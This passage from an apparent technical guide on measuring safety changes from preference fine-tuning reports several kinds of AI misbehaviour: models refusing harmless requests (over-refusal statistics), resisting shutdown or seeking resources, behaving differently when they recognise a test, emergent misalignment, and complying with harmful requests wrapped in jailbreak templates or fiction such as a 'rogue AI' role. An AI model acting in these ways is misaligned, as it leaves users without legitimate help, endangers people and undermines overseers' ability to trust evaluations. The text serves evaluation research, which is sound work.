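No model improved on both measures. The two Qwen models refused less of everything, and Llama refused more of everything. ALLaM lost 4.2 points of harmful-prompt refusal while its over-refusal barely changed, which is simply a worse result. (The fifth model, Fanar, has no direct measurement for this stage.)

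One run per model can't show that Llama will always respond this way. In an earlier version of the DPO experiment, two Llama runs with the data files in different orders had over-refusal rates of 29.5% and 74.8%. The training software also shuffled the data, so the file order may not have caused the difference. A developer can't assume that a recipe will give the same results again, even on the same model.

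Whether Qwen 7B's change is an improvement depends on the product. A general assistant might benefit from 4.9 points less over-refusal, but 2.9 points less refusal of harmful prompts might be unacceptable in a moderation tool. Zbib and colleagues recommend setting a target before choosing a checkpoint. Among the configurations they tested, raising the required refusal rate for harmful prompts from 90% to 95% added 7.8 to 23.4 points of over-refusal, and Fanar couldn't reach 95%.

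### Refusing is not the same as being safe

A model can pass a refusal test because it is unable to answer the prompts. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) studied Hausa, a West African language. They trained one version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 3,000 human-corrected examples and another on those plus 7,000 machine-translated ones. An LLM judge assessed the answers to 500 harmful and 200 harmless prompts and rated how well the refusals were written, on a scale where 1 is best.

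| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Language quality of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100% | 9.6% | 0.02 |
| SFT, 3,000 examples | 100% | 40.5% | 0.24 |
| SFT, 10,000 examples | 100% | 24.5% | 0.35 |
| DPO after either SFT run | 100% | 11.0% | 0.02–0.04 |

The untrained model's perfect score is little evidence of safety, because the model often failed to engage with the Hausa prompt and the judge counted that as a refusal. DPO cut false refusals to 11% without reducing refusals of harmful prompts, but the judge rated 94–95% of the DPO models' refusals as low quality. Lemofouet and colleagues point out that DPO gives the model no direct incentive to write fluently.

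The drop in false refusals may also overstate the improvement. The judge was supposed to rate each answer to a harmless prompt as helpful, partly helpful or refused, with half credit for partly helpful answers. If only 11% were refusals, the average helpfulness score should have been at least 0.445. The reported scores were 0.255 and 0.235, about the same as before training. Many answers must therefore have been unhelpful without being refusals.

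A broken model can also look dangerous. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on multiple-choice science questions, after which it tended to answer safety prompts with a single letter too. Llama Guard, a model trained to detect harmful text, flagged 35.8% of the fine-tuned model's answers, compared with 6.8% of the original model's, even though a single letter can't help anyone do harm. To catch such cases, Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting perplexity alongside safety scores. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to another language model, and it is high for incoherent answers.

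Even a capable model can give a safe answer without refusing, for instance by explaining the danger and pointing to help. In the same study's general instruction-following runs, models complied with more requests than they answered harmfully, and for the smallest model, compliance rose during training while harmfulness fell. Zbib and colleagues had people read 44 responses to harmful prompts that weren't effective refusals. Of these, 25 were harmful, nine mixed refusal with some help, six were confused or irrelevant, and four steered the user toward something safe. So in the worked example above, the fall in non-refusals from 20 to 10 doesn't necessarily mean that harmful compliance fell from 10% to 5%, and someone has to check what the non-refusals contain to find out.

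### How graders count refusals

The simplest grader searches each answer for phrases such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". It counts some compliant answers as refusals and misses some real refusals. Röttger and colleagues found that it counted GPT-4's advice on disposing of a dead hamster as a refusal because the answer began with condolences. Overall, it classified 13.2% of GPT-4's answers to their harmless questions as refusals, whereas human readers counted 8.4%, including partial refusals. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) adds that such rules can't handle soft refusals or answers that open with a warning and then comply.

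Keyword matching can still work for a particular comparison. *Similar Models Learn Differently* searched the first 300 characters of each answer for ten phrases, and a trained classifier agreed with the results on 97–99% of answers. This check included answers from both the SFT and DPO checkpoints, which matters because preference fine-tuning changes style. If a model switches from "I cannot help with that" to "Let's talk about something else", a keyword grader will count fewer refusals even though the model is still refusing.

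Partial refusals also need a scoring rule, as when a model says that killing time is wrong but then suggests ways to pass the time at an airport. On XSTest's harmless questions, an early Llama 2 model refused 38% outright and another 21.6% in part. Its over-refusal rate is 38% if partial refusals count as answers and 59.6% if they count as refusals. *DOG-DPO* (2026) counts each as half, which would give 48.8%. For harmful requests, SORRY-Bench has a stricter and more sensible rule that counts any substantial help with the task as compliance, even after an apology or an ethical warning.

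LLM judges handle varied wording better, but they are more reliable on refusal than on harm. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), two judges agreed almost perfectly on which responses were refusals, with a kappa of about 0.95 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). They agreed much less on whether a response complied unsafely, with a kappa of 0.47 for one model's responses and 0.21 for another's. Replacing the judge in a pilot raised the measured rate of unsafe compliance from 6.4% to 17.4% overall, but the difference between two kinds of prompt fell only from 11.5 points to 9.9. If the same judge scores both checkpoints, the measured change should therefore be more trustworthy than the rate measured for either one.

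Percentage agreement can overstate a judge's reliability when most answers deserve the same verdict (section 2). If two judges each labelled 95% of answers "safe" at random, they would agree 90.5% of the time. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports this kind of inflation in real judgements and warns that adding judges doesn't fix it if they have different ideas of what is safe.

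Automatic graders can also be wrong by enough to hide a real change. In the Arabic study's human audit, the automatic grader put over-refusal at 16.7% and refusal of harmful prompts at 82.0%. After people settled the labels, the figures were 23.3% and 76.7%, so the grader had made the model look better on both measures.

A model used as a judge may refuse to grade some answers. Menezes and colleagues used Claude to score six safety items in Portuguese, and it refused to grade two of them regardless of the answer. Their software averaged the other four scores without reporting that two were missing. When GPT-4 declined to classify 11 of a Mistral model's most harmful answers, Röttger and colleagues counted all 11 as compliance. Dropping them would have made the model look safer than it was.

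### Refusals by topic

An overall refusal rate can hide a problem confined to one type of question. GPT-4 fully refused only 16 of XSTest's 250 harmless questions (6.4%), but it fully refused 13 of the 25 (52%) that asked for fictional characters' private details, such as James Bond's social security number.

A small change in the overall refusal rate can mask a large change on one topic of harmful requests. If a model refused all ten of SORRY-Bench's requests on one topic before preference fine-tuning and none afterwards, its overall refusal rate would fall by only 2.3 percentage points. Ten requests are too few to measure a topic precisely, since one changed answer moves the topic's rate by ten points, but a developer can use them to decide which topics need more test requests.

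Whether a refusal is wanted also depends on the topic. Most models answered SORRY-Bench's requests for legal advice, while Gemini 1.5 Flash consistently refused them, and either behavior could be correct under the developer's policy. Developers should therefore decide which topics the model should refuse before calculating either rate. They should also report political topics separately, because new refusals there can look like a change of opinion in the value tests in section 7.

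## Safety behaviour that was not trained

A model can refuse every plainly worded harmful request in a test, yet comply when a user sets the same request in a story or adds a word limit. Developers can't put every form of misuse into the training data, so they need to know whether safety behaviour carries over to situations the data didn't cover. They can find out with a held-out safety test, which uses prompts and request formats that they didn't use to train the model or choose a checkpoint.

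### Three levels of held-out testing

The easiest held-out test uses new prompts of the same kind as those in training. If the training data contains direct requests for help with fraud, the test contains different ones. A good score shows that the model has done more than memorise its training prompts.

A harder test keeps the harmful content but changes the request format. The user might write in a cipher, invent a fictional setting, spread the request over several messages or ask the model to act through a tool. Developers should test each request in both plain and altered form, because the difference in refusal rates shows how much the format matters.

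The hardest test is of behaviour that training never addressed. For example, a developer who has trained a model only to refuse harmful requests might test whether it seeks resources or resists shutdown. Such behaviour is called instrumental because it would help with almost any goal. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) reports that OLMo 3 32B Think behaved this way in 35.5% of test cases after SFT and 22.4% at the end of reinforcement learning (p = 0.034). These percentages match 27 and 17 cases out of 76, so the size of the drop is uncertain. DPO also took place between the two checkpoints and could have caused some or all of the drop. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the rate rose early in reinforcement learning and fell later, which comparing only the first and last checkpoints would have missed.

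### How choosing a checkpoint uses up a test

A test stops being held out once a developer uses it to pick a model. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true refusal rate of 90%, and the developer runs each on 200 harmful requests. Their scores will vary by chance, with a standard error of about 2 points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 20 scores will be about 94% on average. A developer who picks that checkpoint and reports its score will overstate its refusal rate by about four points.

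Choosing the checkpoint with the best test score inflates that score. Checkpoints from one run tend to fail on the same prompts, which reduces the inflation, but developers also choose datasets and settings by their test scores, which increases it. They can avoid the inflation by running a second test only on the chosen model. If they then retrain until the second score improves, that score will be inflated too.

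In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) split their evaluation into a development suite, which they used while building the models, and an unseen suite, which they kept for the final ones. They designed the unseen tests separately. For instruction-following, the development suite included IFEval, which checks whether answers obey constraints that a program can verify. The unseen suite included a version of IFEval with new kinds of constraint.

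However, all six safety benchmarks were in the development suite, so the unseen suite had no safety tests. Their results still show why the request format matters. HarmBench is a set of harmful requests, and Do-Anything-Now combines harmful behaviours from HarmBench with jailbreak templates, which are texts written to get a model to ignore its rules. The table shows the percentage of requests refused on these two tests and the average safety score on all six benchmarks.

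| Test | Tülu 3 8B, SFT → DPO → final | Tülu 3 70B, SFT → DPO → final |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 98.4 → 94.4 → 94.7 | 98.8 → 97.8 → 97.8 |
| Do-Anything-Now | 88.3 → 69.7 → 62.0 | 93.7 → 69.0 → 67.7 |
| Average of six benchmarks | 93.1 → 87.2 → 85.5 | 94.4 → 89.0 → 88.3 |

In the 70-billion-parameter model, DPO lowered refusals by one point on the plain requests in HarmBench and by nearly 25 points on the jailbreak prompts in Do-Anything-Now. A developer who tested only plain requests would have concluded that DPO did almost no harm. Averaging the benchmark scores also hides most of the loss, partly because the score on XSTest, which includes harmless questions, went up.

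Lambert and colleagues took only the model's most probable answer to each safety prompt, so their tests would miss occasional failures. Goodfire found one such failure in OLMo 2 1B. The model refused one harmful request in all 50,000 samples before reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, but complied in about one sample in 100 afterwards. Its most probable answer may well have been a refusal both before and after this training.

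### Harmful requests with a formatting instruction

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) describes a failure of this kind found in real chat logs. After SFT, OLMo 2 7B refused certain harmful requests with or without an added formatting instruction, such as a word limit. After DPO, it still refused the plain requests but often complied when the instruction was present. For one request, it complied in none of 100 samples without a word limit and in 95 of 100 with one.

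The main test used 120 such requests from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and sampled 100 answers to each. Compliance also rose sharply on a separate set of more natural prompts, and the effect was stronger in the 32-billion-parameter model.

To find the cause, the researchers compared the activations for the SFT model's refusals with those for the DPO model's compliant answers. They ranked the 378,000 preference pairs by how closely the difference between the chosen and rejected answers matched this change in activations. In the highest-ranked pairs, the chosen answer complied with a harmful prompt and the rejected one refused. These prompts often included detailed instructions on tone and format.

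Repeating DPO without the top 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the data, reduced the rate of harmful answers by 63%. Keeping those pairs but switching their labels reduced it by 78%. These are relative reductions, so a rate of 40% would have fallen to about 15% with the pairs removed and 9% with the labels switched. Both results come from retrained models, so they show that the pairs helped cause the behaviour. Removing the pairs didn't noticeably affect math or instruction-following, while switching the labels slightly lowered math scores. Both changes slightly increased over-refusal.

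Another repair removed all pairs with answers from four of the 20 models that supplied the data, and reduced harmful answers by 84%. This figure is probably too high, because four ranking methods each picked a different set of models to remove, and the 84% seems to come from the most successful set, judged on the same 120 requests.

GPT-4o scored the answers, and the highest-scoring one became the chosen answer. The labels may have gone wrong because a refusal ignores the formatting instruction, and GPT-4o could have scored it lower for that. The evidence for this is mixed, though. When Goodfire had a language model rank the pairs by both harmfulness and instruction-following, removing the top pairs worked no better than ranking by harmfulness alone and removing the top pairs.

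### Harmful requests framed as fiction

Dolci, OLMo 3's preference data, also has pairs that reward compliance with harmful requests (section 1). Goodfire notes that many of these requests used a fictional setting as a justification. In one example, the prompt described a world without ethics and gave the model the role of a rogue AI. The chosen answer complied and the rejected one refused.

After DPO, all four models that Bhalla and colleagues tested refused fewer harmful requests than their SFT checkpoints. The models had 7 to 70 billion parameters. Three were trained on Dolci, and the largest, Llama 3.1 70B, was trained on Tülu 3's preference data. All four also refused fewer harmless requests, so part of the change was the general shift towards compliance described in section 5.

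The benchmarks in this comparison measured refusal of harmful requests in general, so they don't show how much of the loss involved fiction. The evidence linking the loss to fiction comes from the content of the preference pairs and from individual answers, such as one in which the DPO model accepted a dangerous request presented as research for a thriller. The table of Tülu 3's results above gives some idea of how large the loss was with its data. The loss was much larger for jailbreak templates than for the average score.

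Repairing the data restored the refusal in the thriller example. According to Goodfire, the model's general performance still improved about as much as with ordinary DPO. Bhalla and colleagues compared several repairs, including removing the harmful pairs and adjusting the training reward using a measure of the unwanted behaviour taken from the model's activations. Adjusting the reward gave the most consistent results across the four models, increasing refusals of harmful requests without a matching rise in over-refusal.

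Filtering can only keep the model from learning to comply with harmful requests, whereas a stronger reward adjustment can teach it to refuse more than the data would. Developers can therefore choose how much general performance to give up for more refusals. If they use a HarmBench score to set the strength of the adjustment, they need a different test to judge the finished model.

### Emergent misalignment

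Narrow training can also affect behaviour that has no obvious connection to the training data. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) reports that models gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming after supervised fine-tuning taught them to write insecure code without warning the user.

Later work shows that the size of the effect depends on the training task. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) measured misaligned answers across many combinations of training and test tasks. After three passes of SFT, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave misaligned answers 47.3% of the time on average if the harmful training data involved tutoring, and 15.0% if it involved summarisation. Qwen3 14B showed a similar gap (44.0% and 16.8%). Most of the damage happened early, and the Llama model trained on tutoring had already reached 45.1% after one pass.

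Those results come from SFT. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) extends the question to preference training, using 1,000 pairs of answers to requests for advice in which the harmful answer is labelled as preferred. It trains language models with SFT and DPO, and reward models, on the same pairs. The test pairs contain answers to the eight open-ended questions that Betley and colleagues used, so a preference for the harmful answers there would indicate spillover. As a control, it trains another set of models on sound medical advice, with the politer answer preferred. The paper reports that the reward models come to score harmful answers above harmless ones. RLHF with such a reward model could then train a language model to give harmful answers.

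This experiment provides little evidence about ordinary preference data, in which only a small share of the labels favours harm. It also scores the language models by which of two prepared answers they assign the higher probability, not by what they write, and section 2 showed that these can differ widely. Broad misalignment from ordinary preference training is therefore much less well established than the failures with formatting and fiction.

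Preference pairs can also prevent emergent misalignment. *Emergent Alignment* (2026) adds a DPO term to narrow fine-tuning, with the model's own misaligned answers as the rejected examples. This made training about 3% longer. Similar attempts with only good examples and an SFT loss failed. Developers who use this method need different questions for the final test, because misaligned answers found during evaluation become training data.

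### Long conversations and tool use

OLMo 3's preference data consists almost entirely of single exchanges (section 4), so this stage of training includes few examples of refusing a user who keeps trying.

A small change in the refusal rate can matter in a long conversation. If a model refuses 95% of harmful requests, and the attempts are independent, a user who tries ten times has a 40% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. If the refusal rate drops to 90%, that chance rises to 65%. Real attempts aren't independent, because the model's earlier refusals are in its context and the user can learn from them. Developers therefore have to test whole conversations instead of extrapolating from single requests.

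A fixed script sends both checkpoints the same user messages, but later messages may not fit the model's replies. Another language model can play the user and adapt to each reply, though the two checkpoints will then receive different messages. Using both methods helps, because a drop in safety that appears with both is unlikely to come from the script or the simulated user alone.

When a model can use tools, the evaluator should check what it does as well as what it writes. A model might express concern and then carry out the harmful task anyway. *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests* describes a test in which a model has access to a document generator and is told to forge a university transcript. Calling the tool with content counts as compliance, and an empty call counts as a refusal. This scoring needs no judge, but it would also count a call with useless content as compliance.

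DPO can make a model worse at writing tool calls, as Yuan's experiment in section 2 showed, and the model may then seem safer than it is. Developers should give both checkpoints harmless tasks with the same tools. If successful calls drop by the same amount on harmful and harmless tasks, the model has probably lost skill rather than become more cautious.

### When the model recognises a test

Safety tests rely on a model behaving the same way in tests as with real users. A model that recognises a test may behave differently, so a measured improvement in safety could come from the model getting better at recognising tests. OpenAI reports that this recognition has already affected the results of alignment tests.

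Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, examined how refusal in Qwen3-32B relates to recognition of a test. They sampled 500 answers to each of 55 harmful prompts, chosen because the model often wrote that it might be being tested. The model refused 35% of the time when its text didn't mention a test, 43% when it wrote that the user was testing its abilities, and 80% when it wrote that the user was testing its safety.

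Recognising a test may not explain all of those differences, because an obviously dangerous prompt can make a model both suspect a test and refuse. The researchers also found that inserting sentences about being tested into the model's reasoning changed how often it complied. But the paper is inconsistent about whether the sentences about safety tests increased or decreased compliance, so this experiment doesn't settle the question.

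Recognizing a test can also make a model look less safe. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* notes that models may comply more readily with harmful requests if there seem to be no real consequences. A developer therefore can't correct for test recognition by subtracting a few points from the refusal rate.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, measured at each stage of training how often OLMo 3 voiced recognition that it was being tested. They sampled three answers to each of 1,000 prompts from MASK, an honesty test, and had GPT-5.4 score each answer from 0 (no sign of recognition) to 3 (adapting to the test). The table shows the share of answers that scored above zero.

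| Checkpoint | OLMo 3 7B | OLMo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| After SFT | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| After DPO | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| After later reinforcement learning | 3.2% | 6.1% |

SFT increased voiced recognition in both models, while DPO had no consistent effect. The largest later change was in the 32-billion-parameter model, whose rate rose from 3.8% to 6.1% during reinforcement learning. Nearly all of these answers showed only weak or ambiguous signs of recognition, and four of the final model's 3,000 answers scored 2 or 3. Prompts that ask for harmful help might produce quite different rates.

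At these rates, answers in which the model says it suspects a test could distort a before-and-after comparison only slightly. For example, if a model refused 80% of requests when it voiced suspicion and 35% otherwise, an increase in voiced suspicion from 3.4% to 6.1% of answers would raise the measured refusal rate by about 1.2 points, even if nothing else changed. The distortion could be much larger with the Qwen prompts, where about a third of the answers mentioned a test.

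The bigger worry is that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in the text. Heidari and colleagues could distinguish test prompts from real user prompts using the activations of each of the six models they studied, but this signal barely predicted which answers would mention a test. The two kinds of prompt also differ in subject and style, so the signal may partly reflect those differences.

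Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, provide more direct evidence that a model's behaviour can depend on recognising a test even when it does not say so. They trained models to add type hints (labels for kinds of data in computer code) more often in test-like settings than in ordinary use. When they resampled the main model's reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of a test, a 7% gap between the two settings remained. In a smaller model, the remaining gap was 65.3%.

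Developers should report refusal rates separately for outputs that mention a possible test and outputs that don't, comparing answers to the same prompt where possible. They should also run the checkpoints from before and after fine-tuning on requests that resemble real use, such as requests from chat logs. If an apparent gain in safety appears only on prompts that look like a benchmark, the model may have learned to recognise tests.

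## Values and the range of opinions

Many questions that people ask a chatbot have no correct answer, such as whether a country should admit more immigrants or whether to tell a friend a painful truth. Preference fine-tuning can change the position a model takes on an issue and which value it favours when two conflict, such as honesty and kindness. It can also reduce the variety of the model's answers, so that everyone who asks a question gets much the same reply.

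Fine-tuning can narrow the range of opinions a model expresses without changing its most common stance. For example, a model might support a carbon tax in 60 of 100 sampled answers and oppose it in the other 40 before a training run, then support it in all 100 afterwards.

### Measuring stances

Developers can measure a model's stances with survey questions that people have already answered. OpinionQA, which Santurkar and colleagues released in 2023, has 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys, along with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. An evaluator records the probability that the model assigns to each option and compares those probabilities with each group's answers.

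This only works once a model can handle the multiple-choice format. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, a study led from Kyoto University, found that three pretrained models chose the first option on at least 94.9% of the questions, whatever it was. Their answers therefore didn't measure opinions, which is another reason to use the SFT checkpoint as the baseline. Fine-tuned models may keep a weaker form of this bias. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, correct for it by showing the options in both orders and averaging the probabilities.

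Users rarely ask a model to pick a numbered option, so evaluators also need open questions. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) used 550 questions on 11 topics such as abortion and the death penalty. The model wrote five answers to each question, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. GPT-4o's labels matched human judgement 92% of the time in a sample of 100 answers. Some developers publish a narrower measure, political even-handedness, in their system cards (section 11).

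Responses labeled "neutral" can include refusals. Bhatia and colleagues examined 500 neutral examples from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and found that 62% were refusals and 38% gave a balanced answer. If a model stops refusing political questions, it will seem less neutral even if its opinions haven't changed. Evaluators should therefore count refusals separately.

### Ranking values

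A value test uses requests in which two values conflict. For example, a manager might ask for help writing feedback for a struggling employee, where a frank answer would differ from a kind one. A judge rates how strongly the model's answer favours each value, and the value with the higher rating wins that comparison.

The evaluator turns the matches into a ranking by fitting the Bradley–Terry model from section 1, with values in place of answers. Fitting finds the scores that make the observed results most probable. If frankness beats kindness in 73% of matches, its score is about one point higher. If kindness also beats tradition in 73%, the model predicts that frankness would beat tradition in 88%, even if the two were never matched. Evaluators can therefore rank hundreds of values with a few matches per pair.

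The scores are relative, so a value can fall in the ranking just because others rose. Using a single score per value also assumes that the model's priorities are the same in every context. A model that favours frankness at work and kindness at funerals would get two middling scores, and neither preference would show in the ranking.

### Measuring variety

For multiple-choice questions, the usual measure of variety is entropy:

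entropy = −sum over options of (probability × log probability)

Dividing the entropy of the model's answers by the logarithm of the number of options gives a value from 0, when the model always picks the same option, to 1, when it picks all of them equally often. Entropy doesn't depend on which options the model prefers, so the evaluator also needs to measure the distance between the model's answers and people's. For options with a natural order, such as "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", the Kyoto team used the Wasserstein distance, which is the average number of steps along the scale that probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The team divided this distance by the largest possible number of steps.

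The table compares two imaginary models with a human population on a question with four ordered options.

| | Share choosing each option | Entropy (0 to 1) | Distance from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 0.92 | 0 |
| Model A | 100%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 0 | 0.33 |
| Model B | 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% | 0.92 | 0.33 |

Both models are equally far from the population. Model A has lost all its variety of opinions, while model B has kept it but leans the opposite way. Measuring only distance from the population or only variety would miss an important difference.

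For free text, the evaluator can label the stance of each answer and compute the entropy of the labels. The evaluator can also convert each answer into a vector that represents its meaning and average the distances between pairs of answers. With either method, both checkpoints need the same sampling temperature, because a higher temperature makes any model's answers more varied.

### Three studies that seem to disagree

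Bhatia and colleagues applied SFT to Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, then preference fine-tuned them with PPO, DPO or SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model. SFT changed stances quickly. During SFT of the 3-billion-parameter Llama on WildChat, the probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38, with nearly all of the increase in the first 9% of training. They conclude that subsequent preference fine-tuning on two common datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, changed stances very little.

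Some of the reported shifts are larger than that conclusion suggests. On UltraFeedback, PPO raised the probability of supporting climate action by 0.20 and SimPO by 0.27. These shifts are smaller than the one from SFT, but a developer would want to know about them.

The Kyoto team reached a more worrying conclusion with data that it controlled. It chose OpinionQA questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave answers on opposite sides of the scale. It reworded half of these questions in 25 ways each for training. A fixed share of the examples favoured group one's majority answer and the rest favoured group two's, with 11 mixtures from 0% to 100%. Two scores describe the result:

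agreement = answers matching group one / (answers matching group one + answers matching group two)

amplification = agreement − group one's share of the training data

The second formula applies when group one's share is above 50%. When it is below 50%, amplification is the share minus agreement, so a positive score always means the model is more lopsided than its data. Answers that match neither group don't count. Suppose group one supplies 70% of the training answers. If 170 of the model's answers match group one and 30 match group two, agreement is 170/200 = 0.85 and amplification is 0.85 − 0.70 = 0.15.

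The table averages the team's amplification scores over three models and three pairs of groups.

| Training route | Questions covered in training | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| SFT, then DPO | 0.17 | −0.07 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 0.09 | −0.08 |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | 0.04 | −0.10 |
| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | 0.13 | −0.09 |

DPO amplified the majority view on the covered questions, but SFT alone amplified it almost as much. Training routes that ended in GRPO amplified it less. On the questions that weren't covered, the models still moved towards the majority group, but usually by less than the mixture would imply.

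The agreement score exaggerates amplification because it uses only the model's most probable answer. A model that learned the 70% mixture perfectly would give group one's answer a probability of 0.7 on every question. Its most probable answer would always match group one's, so its agreement would be 1 and its amplification 0.30. When the team used the full probabilities, amplification on the covered questions persisted but was smaller for every route, especially SFT alone. Amplification largely disappeared when the models reasoned before answering.

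A third project ranked 265 values at each stage of OLMo 3 7B's training, using 43,960 requests. Values related to safety, such as age-appropriateness and sensitivity to trauma, rose during the instruction-following stage of SFT and fell during DPO, while values such as luxury and sexual freedom rose during DPO. The final stage of reinforcement learning changed little. Preference fine-tuning altered this model's values although nobody had designed the data to do so.

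### Refusals in value rankings

That result may partly reflect a change in refusals. In the value test, a language model wrote the judge's example answers, which ranged from strongly opposed to a value to strongly in favour of it. For some values, such as respect for intellectual property, the answers most in favour were consistently refusals.

A drop in refusals can therefore look like a change in many values at once. Suppose age-appropriateness is compared with creative freedom in 100 matches, and wins 20 of them because the model refuses the request. The model splits the other 80 evenly, so age-appropriateness wins 60 in total. If DPO then makes the model comply with those 20 requests, and creative freedom wins them all, age-appropriateness wins only 40. Its score relative to creative freedom falls by 0.81 points, although the model's priorities in the other 80 matches have not changed.

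To test how much refusals affected the value rankings, the researchers calculated a refusal score for each value, which is the share of its most favourable example answers that were refusals. Among leading commercial models, Claude's value rankings had a strong positive correlation with these scores, while the correlation was strongly negative for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. A model's ranking may therefore largely reflect how readily it refuses.

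The researchers then built a second test from requests that Claude 3.7 Sonnet didn't refuse, with example answers that contained no refusals. Changes in the values still correlated with the original refusal scores, though less strongly. A broader trait, such as caution, may link these values even when none of the example answers is a refusal.

Another model might still refuse requests that Claude 3.7 Sonnet answers. A developer comparing two checkpoints can account for this by fitting the ranking twice, once on all matches and once without any request that either checkpoint refused. If a value falls only in the first ranking, a change in refusals probably caused the drop.

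### Data, test or model?

The data explains much of the disagreement. Bhatia and colleagues examined UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF and found that the chosen and rejected answers usually took similar stances, so most pairs provided little signal for changing the model's stance. They then had a language model write one supporting and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. When they labelled the supporting answers as preferred, DPO raised the Llama model's support for abortion by 0.84, compared with 0.07 on UltraFeedback. All the new pairs also dealt with the topics in the test, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of a sharper contrast from that of more relevant data.

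The Kyoto team's data had the same sharp contrast, since each pair set one group's answer against the other's. Its results also fit the idea that DPO needs pairs that consistently favour one side. When the team ran DPO on a balanced mixture, models that already leaned towards one group kept most of that lean. A second round of SFT on a balanced mixture removed the lean.

OLMo 3's preference data did push in one direction, because in many of its pairs the preferred answer complies with a harmful request (section 6). When the researchers who ranked the model's values trained the SFT checkpoint on 16,000 of the pairs with the labels switched, values associated with refusal rose. In another run, they used HH-RLHF pairs in which the preferred answer was the safer one, and the model still became less safe. They attribute this to the preferred answers being much less safe than what the model would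 have written itself.

Differences between tests probably matter too. A model can become less cautious without changing its stance on immigration, and only the value ranking would show this. The stance results may also partly reflect lower caution. Neutral answers became less common in all nine combinations of method and topic that Bhatia and colleagues tabulate for UltraFeedback. If many of those neutral answers were refusals, as in WildChat, part of the shift could be a drop in refusals. Running the stance questions and the value test on the same public OLMo 3 checkpoints would help settle this.

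The choice of model affects the size of a shift but is unlikely to explain the whole disagreement, since all three studies used models of similar size. When Bhatia and colleagues trained on pairs that favoured opposition to climate action, opposition rose by 0.57 in the Llama model but by 0.08 in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which mostly moved from support to neutrality. In the Kyoto experiments, the training route affected amplification more than the model did.

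The evidence is less clear on which training method changes stances most. With the new pairs, DPO usually moved the Llama model much further than PPO did. But Bhatia and colleagues used a learning rate 20 times higher for DPO, which made its updates larger regardless of the objective. In another of their experiments, PPO raised opposition to progressive economic policies by 0.54 and DPO raised it by 0.31.

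Developers should test a model's opinions even when the fine-tuning data contains none. The Kyoto team fine-tuned small models on answers that opinionated teacher models had given to knowledge questions and math problems. On opinion questions, the small models leaned the same way as their teachers on average. The team used SFT, so the result doesn't show that preference pairs have the same effect, but preference data often comes from other models too. Deliberately rewarding a value can also have side effects, including more sycophancy (section 4).

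### How training reduces variety

Even a slight majority among labellers can make a model nearly unanimous. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows that when people's preferences conflict, the best solution for both RLHF and DPO greatly over-represents the majority. Suppose a model starts out equally likely to give either of two answers, and 60% of labellers prefer answer A. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds of A in the reward are 60/40, or 1.5. The solution from section 1 raises these odds to the power 1/β:

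new odds of A = 1.5^(1/β)

With β at 0.1 and 60% of labellers preferring answer A, the odds are about 58 to 1, so the model gives answer A about 98% of the time. If 55% of labellers preferred A, the model would give it 88% of the time. The model would match the labellers' 60% only if β were 1, but typical values are between 0.01 and 0.1. This calculation assumes that training reaches the optimum and that the two answers differ only in the opinion they express, which is rarely true of common preference data.

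The best-known early measurement is by Kirk and colleagues (2023), who found that RLHF made summaries less varied, both for a single prompt and across prompts. Newer work shows that much of the loss can happen before preference fine-tuning. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared the Instruct version of OLMo 3 7B with the Think version, which reasons before it answers, by sampling 16 answers per prompt from checkpoints of each. The table shows the average distance in meaning between answers to the same prompt, for prompts from PRISM (a collection that includes contested topics) and for story prompts.

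| Prompts and version | Pretrained | After SFT | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Instruct | 0.408 | 0.141 | 0.096 | 0.090 |
| PRISM, Think | 0.408 | 0.100 | 0.089 | 0.091 |
| Stories, Instruct | 0.540 | 0.276 | 0.225 | 0.202 |
| Stories, Think | 0.540 | 0.240 | 0.205 | 0.199 |

On PRISM, DPO removed 11% of the pretrained model's variety in the Instruct version, which was 32% of the variety left after SFT. The 32% figure is more relevant for a developer deciding whether to keep the DPO checkpoint.

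The Think version lost more at SFT and less at DPO. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to its SFT data, which came from two teacher models, while the Instruct data drew on more sources. The comparison is confounded because the Instruct version's SFT started from the Think version's SFT checkpoint. Still, it suggests that which stage loses the most depends on the data as well as the method.

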